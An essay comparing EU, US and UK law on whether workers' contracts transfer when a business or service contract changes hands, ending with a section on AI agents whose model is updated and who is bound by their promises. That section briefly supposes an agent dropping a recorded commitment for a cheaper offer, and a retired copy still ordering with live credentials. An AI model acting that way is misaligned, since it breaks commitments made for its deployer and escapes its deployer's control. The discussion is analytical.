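If the chain that bought Eva's bakery had moved its ovens and bakers to a central plant and spread them over three shifts, it could probably still use them together to bake bread, and the bakers' contracts would transfer. If it had sold the ovens for scrap and put a few of the bakers behind shop counters, the link between them would be gone. The test is vague between these examples because almost any group of skilled people and tools remains usable for something similar. The result therefore depends heavily on how broadly a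 judge describes the activity. *Klarenberg* also makes "the way in which its work is organised", which *Süzen* listed as part of an entity's identity, less important.

### A duty that the new employer can refuse

The main objection to *Süzen* is that it is circular. The workers' contracts move because a transfer has happened, but in a cleaning business a transfer happens only if the new employer takes on a major part of the workers. A contractor that hires none of them therefore has no duty to take them on. Personnel Today, a British trade magazine, wrote that workers' right to move should not depend on whether they do move.

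Suppose a contractor wins a contract to clean an office and wants to keep 17 of the 20 current cleaners. If it hires the 17, a court will probably find a transfer, and all 20 contracts then pass to the contractor on their old terms, including those of the three it turned away. If it hires only five, there is probably no transfer, and it can pay even those five less than they earned before. Garde called this paradoxical in a law meant to protect employees, because it gives the contractor a reason not to hire people it otherwise would have hired.

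*Merckx* strengthens the objection, because the court held there that an employer's own unlawful dismissals could not prevent a transfer. A contractor that turns away staff whose contracts should have moved has done something similar, yet after *Süzen* its refusal may prevent a transfer. Defenders of *Süzen* would say that this comparison assumes its conclusion, because no contract should move unless there is a transfer.

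That was part of the defense that Underhill later presented in the English courts on behalf of a cleaning contractor. The argument is that in a labor-intensive business the employees are the undertaking, so if they do not move, no undertaking has transferred, and that a contractor that does not benefit from the old firm's trained staff should not have to pay to employ them. The Court of Justice also reasoned that the old contractor still exists and may have other work for them. A new contractor may also have its own employees who need the work.

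The defense is right about the word "identity". If continuing the same activity is not enough and the business has almost no assets, a court has little to examine except the staff. But the complaint about incentives still stands, and the point about other work is weak for a cleaner whose employer has lost its only contract in town. To protect such workers fully, a court would have to return to *Schmidt* and treat the continuing work as sufficient. A legislature can avoid the problem by writing a separate rule for service contracts, as the United Kingdom did in 2006.

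### Why the contractor refused the staff

Before Parliament acted, the English courts looked for a way to avoid following *Süzen*. A company called Axial had assigned drivers to a car delivery contract, although they spent half their time on other work. A competitor, ECM, won the contract. According to Thompsons' *ECM (Vehicle Delivery Service) Ltd v Cox*, ECM took over no assets or staff, and it delivered the cars differently but for essentially the same customers. ECM had refused to hire the drivers because they claimed that the British transfer regulations applied and were threatening to sue.

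In 1998 the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals in British employment cases, held that a new employer could not limit its obligations "by refusing to comply with them in the first place". The Court of Appeal upheld the result more cautiously in *ECM (Vehicle Delivery) Services Ltd v B Cox and others* in July 1999. It said that ECM's reason for hiring none of the men was a relevant circumstance, and that the Court of Justice had never decided otherwise.

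This stops the most obvious evasion, but it is hard to apply. A contractor may turn workers away because it has enough staff, finds the old team inefficient, or fears the Directive, and often for a mixture of these reasons. The approach is also circular, because ECM could have been avoiding obligations only if it had some, and that depended on whether there was a transfer. Nevertheless, in *ADI v Willer* (2001), two Court of Appeal judges thought that a wish to avoid the regulations could be a strong reason for finding a transfer. The third, Simon Brown, replied that a court could not treat a business as transferred when it had not been.

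The following year, the Court of Appeal moved away from relying on motive in *RCO Support Services Ltd v Unison & Ors* (2002). A health service trust was moving wards, with their doctors, nurses and beds, one at a time from Walton Hospital in Liverpool to Fazakerley Hospital, three miles away. The Walton cleaners worked for a firm called Initial, and many had cleaned the same ward or operating theatre for at least four years. RCO, which won the cleaning contract at Fazakerley, said it would take on 25 cleaners and three supervisors if they resigned from Initial first. None applied, and RCO hired none of them.

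The employment tribunal had found "no dishonourable reason" for RCO's conduct, so the case could not rest on bad faith. Lord Justice Mummery, who had also given judgment in *ECM*, was now inclined to agree with Underhill that the real point was not whether a contractor wished to avoid the law. He said judges should look objectively at all the facts, as in *Spijkers*, including the circumstances in which the contractor decided not to take the staff. RCO needed cleaners and had been willing to employ the existing ones on its own terms. Mummery thought this suggested that RCO itself recognized that the same cleaning operation was continuing. The court therefore upheld the finding of a transfer. It reached the same result for the catering assistants, although RCO had hired only two of them.

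Mummery accepted that *Süzen* had set limits that the Court of Justice had not spelled out before, and that similar work was not enough on its own. But he thought a transfer could still occur when the new contractor took neither assets nor staff. That is a strained reading of a judgment in which the Court of Justice said the Directive does not apply in such a case. The unusual facts made his reading easier to defend, since the wards had moved almost intact and the cleaners were part of the teams that served them. *RCO* gives much less support for finding a transfer in an ordinary office cleaning contract. The decision may even discourage contractors from offering jobs to the existing workers, because RCO's offer became evidence against it, and a firm that simply hired outsiders would create no such evidence.

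*Grafe and Pohle* later gave the English approach some indirect support. The Court of Justice considered why the new bus operator, OSL, had not taken over the old buses, and did not treat their absence as decisive. If the reason for not taking equipment can count, the reason for not taking staff may sometimes count too. The two reasons differ, however, because OSL could not have used the old buses, whereas ECM could have hired the drivers.

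### Thirty-three years after an airline closed

Air Atlantis, a Portuguese charter airline, dissolved in 1993 and dismissed its employees. Its main shareholder, the national airline TAP, took over some of its flights. The employees claimed that this was a transfer of the business and asked for jobs at TAP. In 2009 Portugal's Supreme Court upheld the ruling against them and refused to ask the Court of Justice what counted as a transfer.

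The employees then sued the Portuguese state for the Supreme Court's mistake, and a Lisbon court put the question to the Court of Justice. In *Ferreira da Silva e Brito* (2015), the judges found a transfer because TAP had taken over aircraft leases and charter contracts, along with some staff and small items of equipment. TAP had absorbed them into its own organization, but under the reasoning in *Klarenberg* that did not prevent a transfer, because the staff and assets still served the same activity. The judges also held that the Supreme Court should have referred the question, partly because the concept of a transfer so often caused difficulty across the member states.

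The employees still received no money. The Portuguese courts dismissed their claim against the state, partly because the 2015 judgment relied on case law from after 2009. On a further appeal, the Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the decision it had itself made in 2009 was a sufficiently serious breach of EU law. A state has to pay for such an error only if the rule it broke was meant to give people rights, the breach was sufficiently serious, and the breach directly caused their loss.

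The Court of Justice answered on 8 September 2026 in case C-293/24. According to its *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026), the Directive's rules on transfers do give workers rights, and the breach appeared serious enough. The 2015 solution was already apparent from judgments from before the 2009 decision, and the Supreme Court had departed from them without making the reference it was obliged to make. It must also have known that a request about its approach was already pending before the Court of Justice.

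The two rulings are in some tension. In 2015 the judges relied on how often the concept of a transfer confused national courts, but in 2026 they considered the right answer for Air Atlantis apparent from the older cases. Both can be true, since a test that is difficult in general can still give a clear answer on strong facts. Much of the delay also came from the Portuguese Supreme Court's refusal to refer a question to the EU Court of Justice and from the rules on suing a state, not from the test. Still, several Portuguese courts did not find a transfer, even though the airline's aircraft, flights and some of its staff had gone to its parent company. The Supreme Court must now verify that its own breach was serious enough and decide whether it caused the former employees' losses.

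## The two systems compared on the same facts

The Lockheed guards kept their union but not their old contract, and the Court of Justice left Spijkers's claim to the Dutch courts. Neither case alone shows how much of the outcome came from the law and how much from the facts. Applying each system's law to the other case's facts makes that easier to see.

### The Lockheed guards under EU law

Suppose the Directive had applied in California in 1967. Guarding depends mainly on people, so under *Süzen* there would be a transfer if Burns continued the work and hired a major part, in numbers and skills, of the guards Wackenhut had assigned to the plant. Burns did the same work at the same posts and hired 27 of those guards.

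The size of Wackenhut's team is less clear. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion gives 42 as the size of Burns's force, while the summary printed above it refers to 42 Wackenhut guards. The Board's lawyer also put Wackenhut's unit at "about 42", according to the transcript of the oral argument in *National Labor Relations Board vs. Burns International Security Services, Inc* (1972). With 42 Wackenhut guards, the share would be 64 percent, but the result doesn't depend on that exact number. Wackenhut would have needed at least 55 guards at the plant for 27 to be less than half, and nothing in the case suggests that it had that many.

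The guards' skills also point to a transfer. The Board's lawyer said that Burns had tried to hire as many of the guards as possible because they held the security clearances the work required. Burns brought its own supervisors, which counts slightly against a transfer. It had no dealings with Wackenhut, but the Directive applied in *Abler* even though the new caterer bought nothing from the old one. An EU court would probably find a transfer.

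Every guard on Wackenhut's Lockheed team would then have become a Burns employee on 1 July, including those Burns had not hired. Burns would have had to follow the union contract until it expired in 1970, or for at least a year in a member state that chose the shortest period. A guard whose contract promised a raise in the spring of 1968 would have received the raise in either case.

A colleague whom Wackenhut had fired in May for recruiting union members would be in a weaker position. The Directive transfers contracts that exist on the transfer date, so she could probably claim her job from Burns only if national law treated the dismissal as void and her contract as still in force. Her claim against Burns would also be weak in the United States, because Burns never dealt with Wackenhut.

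Under the Directive, the union's position would have been less secure than the contract. If Burns had absorbed the Lockheed team into its other Southern California operations, the old representatives would have been guaranteed their role only until the guards could choose new ones. American law instead protected the guards' union but not their terms.

This comparison assumes that Burns would have hired the same people under either law. In 1967 it could expect that hiring the old guards would, at worst, create a duty to bargain. Under the Directive it would also have had to keep their pay and take on their colleagues, so it might have tried harder to find its own guards with the right clearances.

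### The slaughterhouse under American law

Spijkers would almost certainly lose in the United States. A buyer of assets doesn't have to hire the seller's employees, so Benedik would owe him neither a job nor wages from the date of the sale. The National Labor Relations Act prohibits a buyer from rejecting workers for belonging to a union, but it doesn't protect supervisors, and as an assistant manager Spijkers was probably one.

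His former colleagues might do better if they had a union. Benedik took on all but two of the staff, in the same building and, as the Dutch courts accepted, for the same kind of work. The closure lasted about six weeks, much less than the seven months in *Fall River*. The loss of the old customers would matter little to the Board, because a slaughterman's job is much the same whoever buys the meat. So Benedik would probably have to bargain, unless it had brought in at least as many workers from elsewhere. It could still set its own pay from the first day if it had announced this in time.

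The date of Colaris's insolvency matters more in Europe than it would in the United States. Advocate General Slynn noted in his opinion for the Court of Justice that the Dutch court's questions were based on the assumption that Colaris was not yet in liquidation when it sold the slaughterhouse. If it had been, the bankruptcy exception could have defeated Spijkers's claim. In the United States, WRS bought a car window business from a receiver and still had to pay for the old owner's unfair labor practice.

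So the two systems would probably agree that both businesses continued, and disagree mainly about what the workers could claim as a result.

### Two different fractions

On other facts, the two systems would give different answers about continuity itself, because they use different denominators. To decide whether a new employer must bargain, the Board divides the number of old workers the employer hired by the size of the *new* workforce and looks for a majority. Under *Süzen*, a court divides the same number by the size of the *old* workforce and asks whether the result is a "major part", which has no fixed percentage. The two fractions are equal if the workforce stays the same size, so in *Burns* it hardly matters whether the 42 guards were the old employer's or the new employer's.

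Suppose 60 unionized cleaners look after an office complex. The owner closes most of it, and a new contractor needs only 20 cleaners and hires 14 of them from the old team. The US test uses their share of the new workforce, which is 70 percent, so the contractor probably has to bargain with their union. The *Süzen* test uses their share of the old team, which is only 23 percent, so there is probably no transfer under EU law. The 14 would then start on whatever terms the contractor offers, and the other 46 would have no claim against it.

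Now suppose the complex grows. The old team had 20 cleaners, and the new contractor hires 18 of them along with 32 others, all starting on the same day. The 18 are 90 percent of the old team, so in Europe all 20 contracts move to the contractor, including those of the two cleaners it rejected. But they are 36 percent of the new workforce, so in the United States the contractor has no duty to bargain with their union. A company can hire all the old workers and still avoid that duty if it has enough other employees when the Board counts.

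The case of the shrinking complex might be decided differently in Europe if 20 of the 60 cleaners had always worked in the building that stayed open. A judge could treat those 20 as the business, and 14 of 20 is again 70 percent. The law is unsettled on how far a judge may do this. Holmes contrasts two cases in *A Practical Guide to TUPE and Employee Transfers*. In *Fairhurst Ward Abbotts*, an English court accepted that part of a maintenance contract could become a separate business for the first time when the customer split the contract in two. In *Amatori*, the European court held that the Directive does not apply unless the part being transferred already had enough independence before the transfer. The Board faces a similar choice when it decides which jobs belong in the bargaining unit.

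Each fraction suits its purpose. A union's right to represent a workforce depends on majority support among the people who work there now, so the Board looks at the new workforce. The Directive protects the contracts of people who worked for the old employer, so a court looks at how much of their team the new employer kept. The European count has the worse side effect, though, because it is least likely to protect the old workers when a customer cuts a service, which is when they are most likely to lose their jobs.

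Under the EU directive, equipment can matter more than the share of workers rehired. In *Oy Liikenne*, the rehired Helsinki drivers made up 73 percent of the old team and 65 percent of the new one, but there was no transfer because the new operator did not take over the old buses. Under US law, a union would probably have kept its right to represent the drivers, since driving a new bus on the same route is much the same job. In *Abler*, the kitchen staff's contracts transferred to a caterer that did not want to employ them. In the United States, a caterer that hired none of the staff would have no duty to bargain unless it had rejected them because of their union.

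### The British rule for service contracts

The United Kingdom has a third test, which does not depend on how many workers the new employer takes on. The UK's *Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) Regulations 2006*, usually called TUPE, keep the Directive's test for the sale of a business and add a second kind of transfer, the "service provision change". This happens when a client hands work to a contractor, replaces one contractor with another, or takes the work back in-house.

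The rule applies only if, immediately before the change, there is an "organised grouping of employees" in Great Britain whose principal purpose is to do that work for that client. The grouping can be one person. The client must intend the work to continue, and not just for a single short task. The work must not consist mainly of supplying goods, so the rule does not cover a firm that only delivers sandwiches to a canteen. Since 2014 the regulations have also stated that the new contractor's activities must be "fundamentally the same" as the old one's.

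The government added the rule because it knew the European test was uncertain, according to Brightmine's *Service provision changes and TUPE*. Article 8 of the Directive permitted this by letting states give workers more protection. McMullen, in *Case law relating to service provision changes under the Transfer of Undertakings*, explains that the government meant the new test to operate independently of the test for business transfers.

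The Lockheed guards would have a much stronger case under this rule than under the Directive. Their team existed to guard one client's plant, and the client moved the same work to another firm. All their contracts would move to Burns even if Burns had refused to hire any of them. The eight school cleaners in *Süzen* would probably be protected too. The rule would not help Spijkers, because Colaris sold its slaughterhouse and was not performing a service for a client.

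The protection has limits. A worker may refuse to move to the new employer, but her job then usually ends and the law does not treat her as dismissed. Raises that unions and employers agree on after the transfer do not bind a new employer that had no part in the negotiations. The new employer must recognize the old union only if the transferred group keeps a distinct identity.

A contractor can no longer avoid TUPE by refusing to take on the staff, so disputes are now about whether the work is still the same. *Make Work Pay* (2026), a submission by the British trade union federation, the TUC, says that employers commonly tell unions that TUPE does not apply and leave them to challenge this in a tribunal. The TUC wants TUPE to apply even when the activities are no longer fundamentally the same, the client divides the work among several contractors, or the client itself changes.

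The complaint about enforcement is convincing, since a cleaner can rarely afford to challenge an employer's legal opinion. The wider definition is harder to defend in full. Suppose a warehouse replaces 12 night guards with cameras and one operator at an alarm company. If the work does not have to stay the same, the alarm company might have to take on all 12 guards, whom it cannot use. It could make them redundant, but it would have to pay for the warehouse's decision.

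The rule remains in force, although the UK has left the EU and is considering reform. The UK government's call for evidence, *Make Work Pay* (2026), ran from 8 April to 1 July 2026 and asked, among other things, whether it is clear when a transfer has taken place. It proposed no specific changes, and ministers plan to consult on proposals later.

The government wants to make TUPE easier for businesses and more protective of workers. PLC Magazine's *TUPE* calls these aims "perhaps somewhat inconsistent", but a clearer definition of "fundamentally the same" could serve both. Widening the definition would benefit workers mainly at the expense of contractors and their clients.

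### The three tests side by side

The American column below covers purchases of assets and changes of contractor. After a merger or a share sale, the old obligations generally continue.

| | United States | The Directive | UK service provision change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers continuity | The retained workers' jobs are essentially unaltered and, for bargaining, most of the new workforce comes from the old one | The business keeps its identity, which in cleaning or guarding usually requires a major part of the old staff to move | An organised team did the work for a client, and the work stays fundamentally the same |
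| What carries over | The duty to bargain and the duty to remedy past unfair labor practices, but not the union contract | Employment contracts, wage debts and current collective terms, but often not company pensions | Much the same as under the Directive |
| Does the new employer's knowledge matter? | Yes, for past unfair labor practices | No | No |
| Does consent matter? | The new employer must agree before the old contract binds it | Neither employer has to agree, but a worker may refuse to move | Neither employer has to agree, but a worker who refuses usually loses her job |
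| When the test applies | For bargaining, once the new workforce is large and varied enough to be representative | On the transfer date | When the work changes hands, looking at the team as it was just before |
| How an employer can avoid it | Hire mostly outsiders, for reasons other than the union, or change the business substantially | Take few of the old staff or, in work that depends on equipment, bring its own | Change the work or divide it among many contractors |

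The difference in timing affects who faces uncertainty. An American employer that is still hiring may not know for months whether it has to bargain. In Europe all the contracts transfer on one date, which the two employers cannot postpone under *Celtec*, a ruling Holmes cites. He suggests that in a cleaning business this date may be when a large part of the old team starts work for the new employer, and that the others' contracts transfer then too. But a worker may have to wait years for a court to decide that the transfer happened.

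American law can sometimes protect workers better than the Directive and TUPE. The TUC quotes one university and college union's account of an unnamed employer that moved staff into a wholly owned subsidiary, apparently to stop providing an expensive pension. The jobs, premises and customers stayed the same. Because TUPE excludes most company pension rights, the transfer itself allowed the employer to offer a worse scheme. An American court that found the subsidiary to be the old employer in disguise would hold it to the union contract, including any pension terms. That rule would help staff without a union contract much less.

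### The case for leaving new employers free

The Supreme Court's main economic argument in *Burns* was that holding buyers to the old labor contract's terms can discourage them from rescuing failing businesses. DuRoss wrote in 1989 that new labor liabilities would make such rescues unaffordable and leave fewer jobs.

In an ordinary sale, a lower price can cover much of the cost of keeping the old terms. Suppose a bakery would be worth €1 million to a buyer who could set new wages, and keeping the old terms would cost €400,000. The buyer can still offer €600,000, so the seller bears the cost and the bakery stays open. But if keeping the old terms would cost €1.2 million, the buyer would not take the bakery even for nothing, and all the workers might lose their jobs.

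The argument is therefore strongest for failing businesses. The Directive's bankruptcy exception partly answers it, but a business may need new terms well before it goes bankrupt, because its customers may have left by then.

DuRoss also objected that buyers cannot reduce their offer for a liability they cannot foresee, and he blamed the "unpredictable and confusing" American criteria for successorship. The same criticism applies to the Directive. Holmes calls the question of whether a business has transferred "one of the most mercurial aspects of TUPE". A clear rule may deter fewer buyers than an unpredictable one, even if the clear rule costs them more.

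Bargaining freedom can also help workers, since their union can immediately ask a richer successor for more. This is an advantage for workers who are hard to replace, but it does little for a union that could not win a strike and nothing for the many American workers who have no union.

### The case for moving the contracts

Workers have no say in the sale of a business or the choice of a contractor, yet they have usually arranged their lives around one job. The buyer can inspect the accounts, negotiate the price or refuse the deal, and the seller receives the money. It seems fair that the parties who choose the change should pay to keep the promises it would otherwise break. The Directive also protects workers without a union, whom *Burns* does not help.

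The case for transferring the old terms automatically is especially strong for service contracts. At the oral argument in *Burns*, the union's lawyer, Gordon Gregory, quoted a brief in which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce acknowledged that a firm providing a service such as guarding can generally save only on labor. Gregory concluded that Burns could ignore the union contract and compete on labor costs alone. If the old terms transferred automatically, every bidder would start with the same wage bill and would have to win on management, methods or a smaller profit.

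But the customer would lose some of the benefit of competition. If Lockheed was overpaying for guards because Wackenhut had negotiated badly, changing contractors would not solve the problem until the old terms ended. A contractor that expected to lose the contract could also agree to generous raises that its rival would have to pay, a danger the Board noticed in the Air Force base case. A time limit on inherited terms, such as the one-year minimum the Directive allows for collective agreements, reduces both problems while still protecting workers on the first day.

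The argument about rescuing businesses is weak when a solvent customer wants the same cleaning or guarding from a different contractor. Yet new employers can most easily avoid both the American duty to bargain and the Directive in these cases, because they can replace the staff. The British rule addresses this problem directly, as do the American state and city laws that make new contractors keep the staff for a time. The British design is probably the best of the three for routine service contracts, provided it does not extend to work that has really changed.

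### Little evidence on jobs, wages or sales

The evidence for these economic claims is thin. DuRoss reported that 12,200 companies and corporate divisions had changed hands over four years in the 1980s, for $490 billion. The rules in *Burns* and *Golden State* already applied then, so they did not stop a boom in takeovers. But the figure does not show how many other sales the rules prevented, or what happened to the workers' pay.

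European governments have not had much better figures, as the European Commission found in 2007 when it asked them about insolvent companies. The British call for evidence asked employers to estimate what a transfer had cost them. It was partly meant to update the government's understanding of how common transfers are, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026). The TUC bases its claims about low compliance on its member unions' experience, which is useful for finding problems but cannot show how often they occur.

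Britain's 2006 reform changed the rule for service contracts but kept the old test for business sales, so a researcher could measure the new rule's effects by comparing pay and job losses in the two groups before and after the reform. The comparison would probably understate those effects, because English courts had already protected some workers in cases such as *ECM* and *RCO*. It would also need records that link each worker to both the old and the new employer.

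## What an update changes in an AI agent, and who is bound by its promises

In the labor cases, the workers stayed the same while their employer changed. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, can itself change while its user stays the same. Suppose the chain that bought Eva's bakery uses an agent to buy flour. On 1 September, the agent agrees to buy ten tonnes a month from a mill for a year at €500 a tonne. It also tells the mill it will give two weeks' warning before asking other mills for prices. In December, the chain replaces the AI model that the agent runs on.

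The chain is the agent's deployer, the company that uses the agent to act on its behalf. The mill is the counterparty, the one the agent made commitments to. After December, the mill may wonder whether it is still dealing with the same agent, and whether that matters.

### The parts of a working agent

The model is the trained network that reads the mill's messages and writes the replies, but it keeps no record of either. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call language models "stateless" because a model will not recall an earlier commitment unless someone supplies the exchange again. Other software therefore has to store the flour agreement and include it in the model's input when it is relevant.

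| Part | In the flour agent | What could happen to a promise if an update replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads offers and decides how to answer | The record survives, but the agent may act on it differently |
| Memory | Notes on prices, orders and agreements | The agent may lose its only record of the promise |
| Instructions and tools | A spending limit, and the code that places orders | A new rule may conflict with the promise |
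| Credentials | Passwords and keys for email and payments | The agent may be unable to pay or reach the mill |
| Harness | The software that calls the model and runs the tools | The agent may lose a conversation in progress |
| Host | The computer it all runs on | Probably nothing, if everything else moves |

An update may replace one or more of these parts. A promise can also be lost without any update, because a record of a conversation does not automatically become part of an agent's memory. Somebody has to write rules that identify commitments and save them.

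Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, argue that the lasting agent consists of its identity, its memory and its "executable body". Identity covers such things as its name, relationships and values, and memory includes unfinished work. The body is its code, instructions, tools and policies. They treat the model, the harness and the host as replaceable, along with the chat and email accounts through which people reach the agent. On their view the mill is dealing with the same agent in January as in September, provided that the change of model followed six rules:

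1. The agent's identity and recorded history carry over, and any change to the identity follows declared rules.
2. Its memory continues from the earlier memory, and nobody silently resets it.
3. Its body stays at the same version unless someone separately authorizes a change.
4. Only one running version at a time has authority to act as the agent.
5. Any gain or loss of abilities is visible, and does not pass for a change of identity.
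6. The name of the new model, computer or chat account does not overwrite the agent's own.

Replacing the model in this way is a migration, and the same agent continues. Copying means running the same saved state in two places at once. The copies can't both safely act as the one agent unless somebody coordinates them. If the chain copied its agent for a second region, both copies would have the mill in memory, and each might order ten tonnes. Forking creates a separately controlled agent with its own identity and private memory.

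The rule about authority works only among versions that obey it. As Zhao and Zhao acknowledge, it cannot stop a stray copy that still has working passwords. The chain would have to cancel the old agent's credentials, or the mill might receive orders from an agent the chain believed it had retired.

These rules track who authorized a change and whether the records connect, so they suit an engineer moving an agent between systems but are less useful to a counterparty. A "memory repair" authorized through the chain could delete the two-week promise, and the agent would still count as the same one. The two researchers accept that an agent could also behave quite differently and still count as the same one.

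### From Codex to Claude

Zhao and Zhao tested their design on an agent that already had long-term memories. It ran on a GPT-5.6 model through Codex, OpenAI's harness. After moving it from a laptop to a desktop and back, they replaced the model and harness with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Code, both from Anthropic. They then moved it from one chat service to another. Digital fingerprints of its identity and memory still matched, its body was at the same version, and it kept the identifiers of 22 past tasks.

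The test showed that records can survive a change of model, but it did not test whether the agent would keep a promise, because the agent had no unfinished task and no action pending with anyone outside during these moves. The model and the harness changed together, so nobody could have separated their effects. The two researchers do not claim that the agent behaved the same way afterward, and outsiders can't check because the researchers have kept its memories and conversations private.

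A later experiment tested something closer to a pending promise. In five trials, an agent running on Codex did the first step of a small calculation, then moved to another AI system, Muse, which finished the calculation. The agent then returned to Codex with the result. All five trials worked the first time, as did five comparison runs without a move. But a person relayed the messages to and from Muse, whose underlying model is unknown, and the task was simple arithmetic, which gave the agent no reason to disregard its record. An agent that has to order flour for the eighth month of a contract does have such a reason if a cheaper mill has made an offer.

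### Whether conduct survives a new model

In September 2026 the same two researchers published *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026), a benchmark for which they wrote 16 fictional identities, each with a name, a predecessor, a mission, ranked values and rules about who may change them. They installed every identity on three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) and ran 32 tests on each installation, which produced 1,536 answers. In some tests the agent had to state facts about the identity. In others it had to choose between lawful and equally practical actions, where its stated values should have settled the choice.

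All three models had the same identity files but did not apply them equally well. On tests of behavior, Sol scored 79.7 percent for the first eight identities, against 56.8 for Terra and 56.2 for Luna. For the other eight, the scores were 83.3, 55.7 and 65.6. If a deployer moved an agent from Sol to Terra, the agent might therefore keep all its instructions but follow them less often.

However, the benchmark compared fresh installations rather than following any agent through such a move. It used one answer per test, and all three models came from the same company. The scores also depend on the grader. GPT-6 Astra graded the answers, and when Claude Opus 5 regraded half of them, its overall average was 12.5 points lower.

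Another result does not depend on a grader. The agents named their predecessor in all 48 combinations of identity and model when asked directly, but in only one when asked to describe themselves, including where they came from. In a follow-up with eight identities, the researchers explicitly asked for the predecessor and other details, and seven of the eight answers included the predecessor. An agent can evidently have a fact on file and leave it out unless someone asks for it explicitly. These facts were about the agent itself, but the same might happen with a promise on file. The flour agent could recite its two-week promise when asked about it and still write to other mills without warning.

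A 2025 working paper for the legal software company Filevine tested whether five AI models would advise a party to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity came along and the party could fully compensate the other side. Rizner, one of the paper's two authors, summarized it in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* on Vanderbilt Law School's website. Across 158,388 decisions, the models gave very different advice on the same facts. Without any instruction to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent of the time.

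All the models correctly calculated that breach began to pay at about $2,001. Rizner suggests that their recommendations may differ because their developers built in different norms. A clause that fixed the damages in advance raised the rate at which the models recommended breach by an average of 8.9 percentage points. Telling Claude Opus 4.1 to act as the client's attorney raised its rate by 24.4 points, while the same instruction lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21. A deployer could therefore change how readily an agent recommends breach by editing its instructions, without changing the model.

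The percentages are no guide to current models, because the models tested are now old. GPT-5 dates from 7 August 2025, and the others can't be newer than the 2025 working paper. The models were also advising a client, and the study did not test whether a model would break its own promise. Two capable models can probably still read the same contract, do the same sums and recommend opposite things, so the mill has some reason to worry about the change of model in December.

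### The deployer owes what its agent agreed

The mill's flour contract is with the chain, which protects the mill better than the agent's good conduct does. Lawyers disagree about how to describe this arrangement. The leading American summary of agency law, quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026), defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and software is not a legal person. Deborah DeMott, the law professor responsible for drafting that summary, regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". According to Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), this makes the software's ability to operate independently legally irrelevant.

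Kolt finds agency law more useful, at least for thinking about how much discretion an AI agent should have and how a user can ensure its loyalty. He doubts that its usual remedies, such as monitoring, will work on software that acts so fast and makes decisions that are so hard to interpret. On either view, the chain is responsible for the deal, whether its agent is more like an employee or a telephone.

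American law on electronic contracts leads to the same result. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. According to Mondaq, courts deciding this have to ask what the deployer delegated and whether the agent stayed within it, but they need not ask whether a machine has intentions or legal personality. If the chain had authorized orders of up to €1,000 a month, it might dispute an agreement to spend €5,000. The December update would not strengthen that argument, which the chain could already have made in September.

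A Canadian tribunal and a German court have rejected the argument that a chatbot is legally separate from the business that deploys it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a German appeals court, has since held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's misstatements to consumers, rejecting the defense that the chatbot was a third party.

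California has barred a related defense by statute. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that defendants can still contest causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. The word "modified" is broad enough to cover a company that updates an agent.

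The two cases concerned false statements, and the statute concerns harm, so none of them settles who must perform a contract an agent made. But they make it hard for a deployer to argue that its agent was a separate party. Deployers sometimes back out in other ways, as when a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car (Hughes, 2026, *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*). A business can generally withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, so the dealer did not necessarily break a contract. The dealer's situation differs from that of the mill and the chain, which already have an agreement.

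An update by the same deployer therefore releases no one from a contract. The chain is the same company in January as in September, just as EPE stayed the same employer when Echlin bought its shares. Suppose the update erased the agent's memory, so that the agent stopped ordering after four months and left the mill with 80 tonnes that the chain had agreed to buy. If the mill could sell them elsewhere for only €440 a tonne, it would lose €4,800 and could claim that sum from the chain without having to prove anything about the agent's identity.

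### When the agent's identity starts to matter

The mill's position changes if the agent moves to a new deployer. Suppose the chain sells its purchasing department, including the agent's memory, instructions and accounts, to another company. The agent keeps writing to the mill under the same name, but on behalf of a company that never agreed to buy the mill's flour. As in other asset sales, the buyer would not normally take on the chain's debts. The chain still owes the mill money, though it may have closed its bakeries and have no use for flour.

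Unlike a slaughterhouse, an agent can be copied, so the chain could sell it and still keep it. Both companies would then have an agent whose memory included the promise to give the mill two weeks' warning. Zhao and Zhao would call the buyer's agent a fork if the buyer controlled it separately. They leave open who is responsible when several copies of one agent run at once.

Even without a sale, a court might not enforce the two-week promise, because the mill gave nothing specific in return and the agent may have meant it only as a courtesy. Agents also make many small arrangements that nobody would take to court, such as which of two delivery firms' agents books a loading dock first. If the law does not make the deployer keep such a promise, whether it is kept depends on the deployer's goodwill and on what the updated agent does, so the mill has a practical reason to ask whether the agent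 it dealt with in September still exists.

### Making the agent itself answerable

The question would also matter if the law placed duties on the agent as well as its deployer. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that it should, because people cannot supervise everything their agents do. If a shop assistant commits a crime that the shop could not have foreseen, punishing only the shop will not deter the next assistant. The paper argues that AI agents, like shop assistants, pursue goals their users do not fully know, and will respond to penalties that make those goals harder to reach.

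A penalty works only if it falls on the right agent, and agents are hard to tell apart. One agent may start 17 copies of itself, consult another company's model and shut most of the copies down within minutes. Updates make it even harder to identify an agent. Arbel and colleagues describe an agent that receives new weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), new instructions and new conversations. They compare it to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaced its planks one by one, and conclude that continuity of beliefs and goals does not determine how much an agent can change before it becomes a different one.

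Their solution avoids the question by creating a legal entity that stays the same even when its software changes. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to identify themselves, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on public record.

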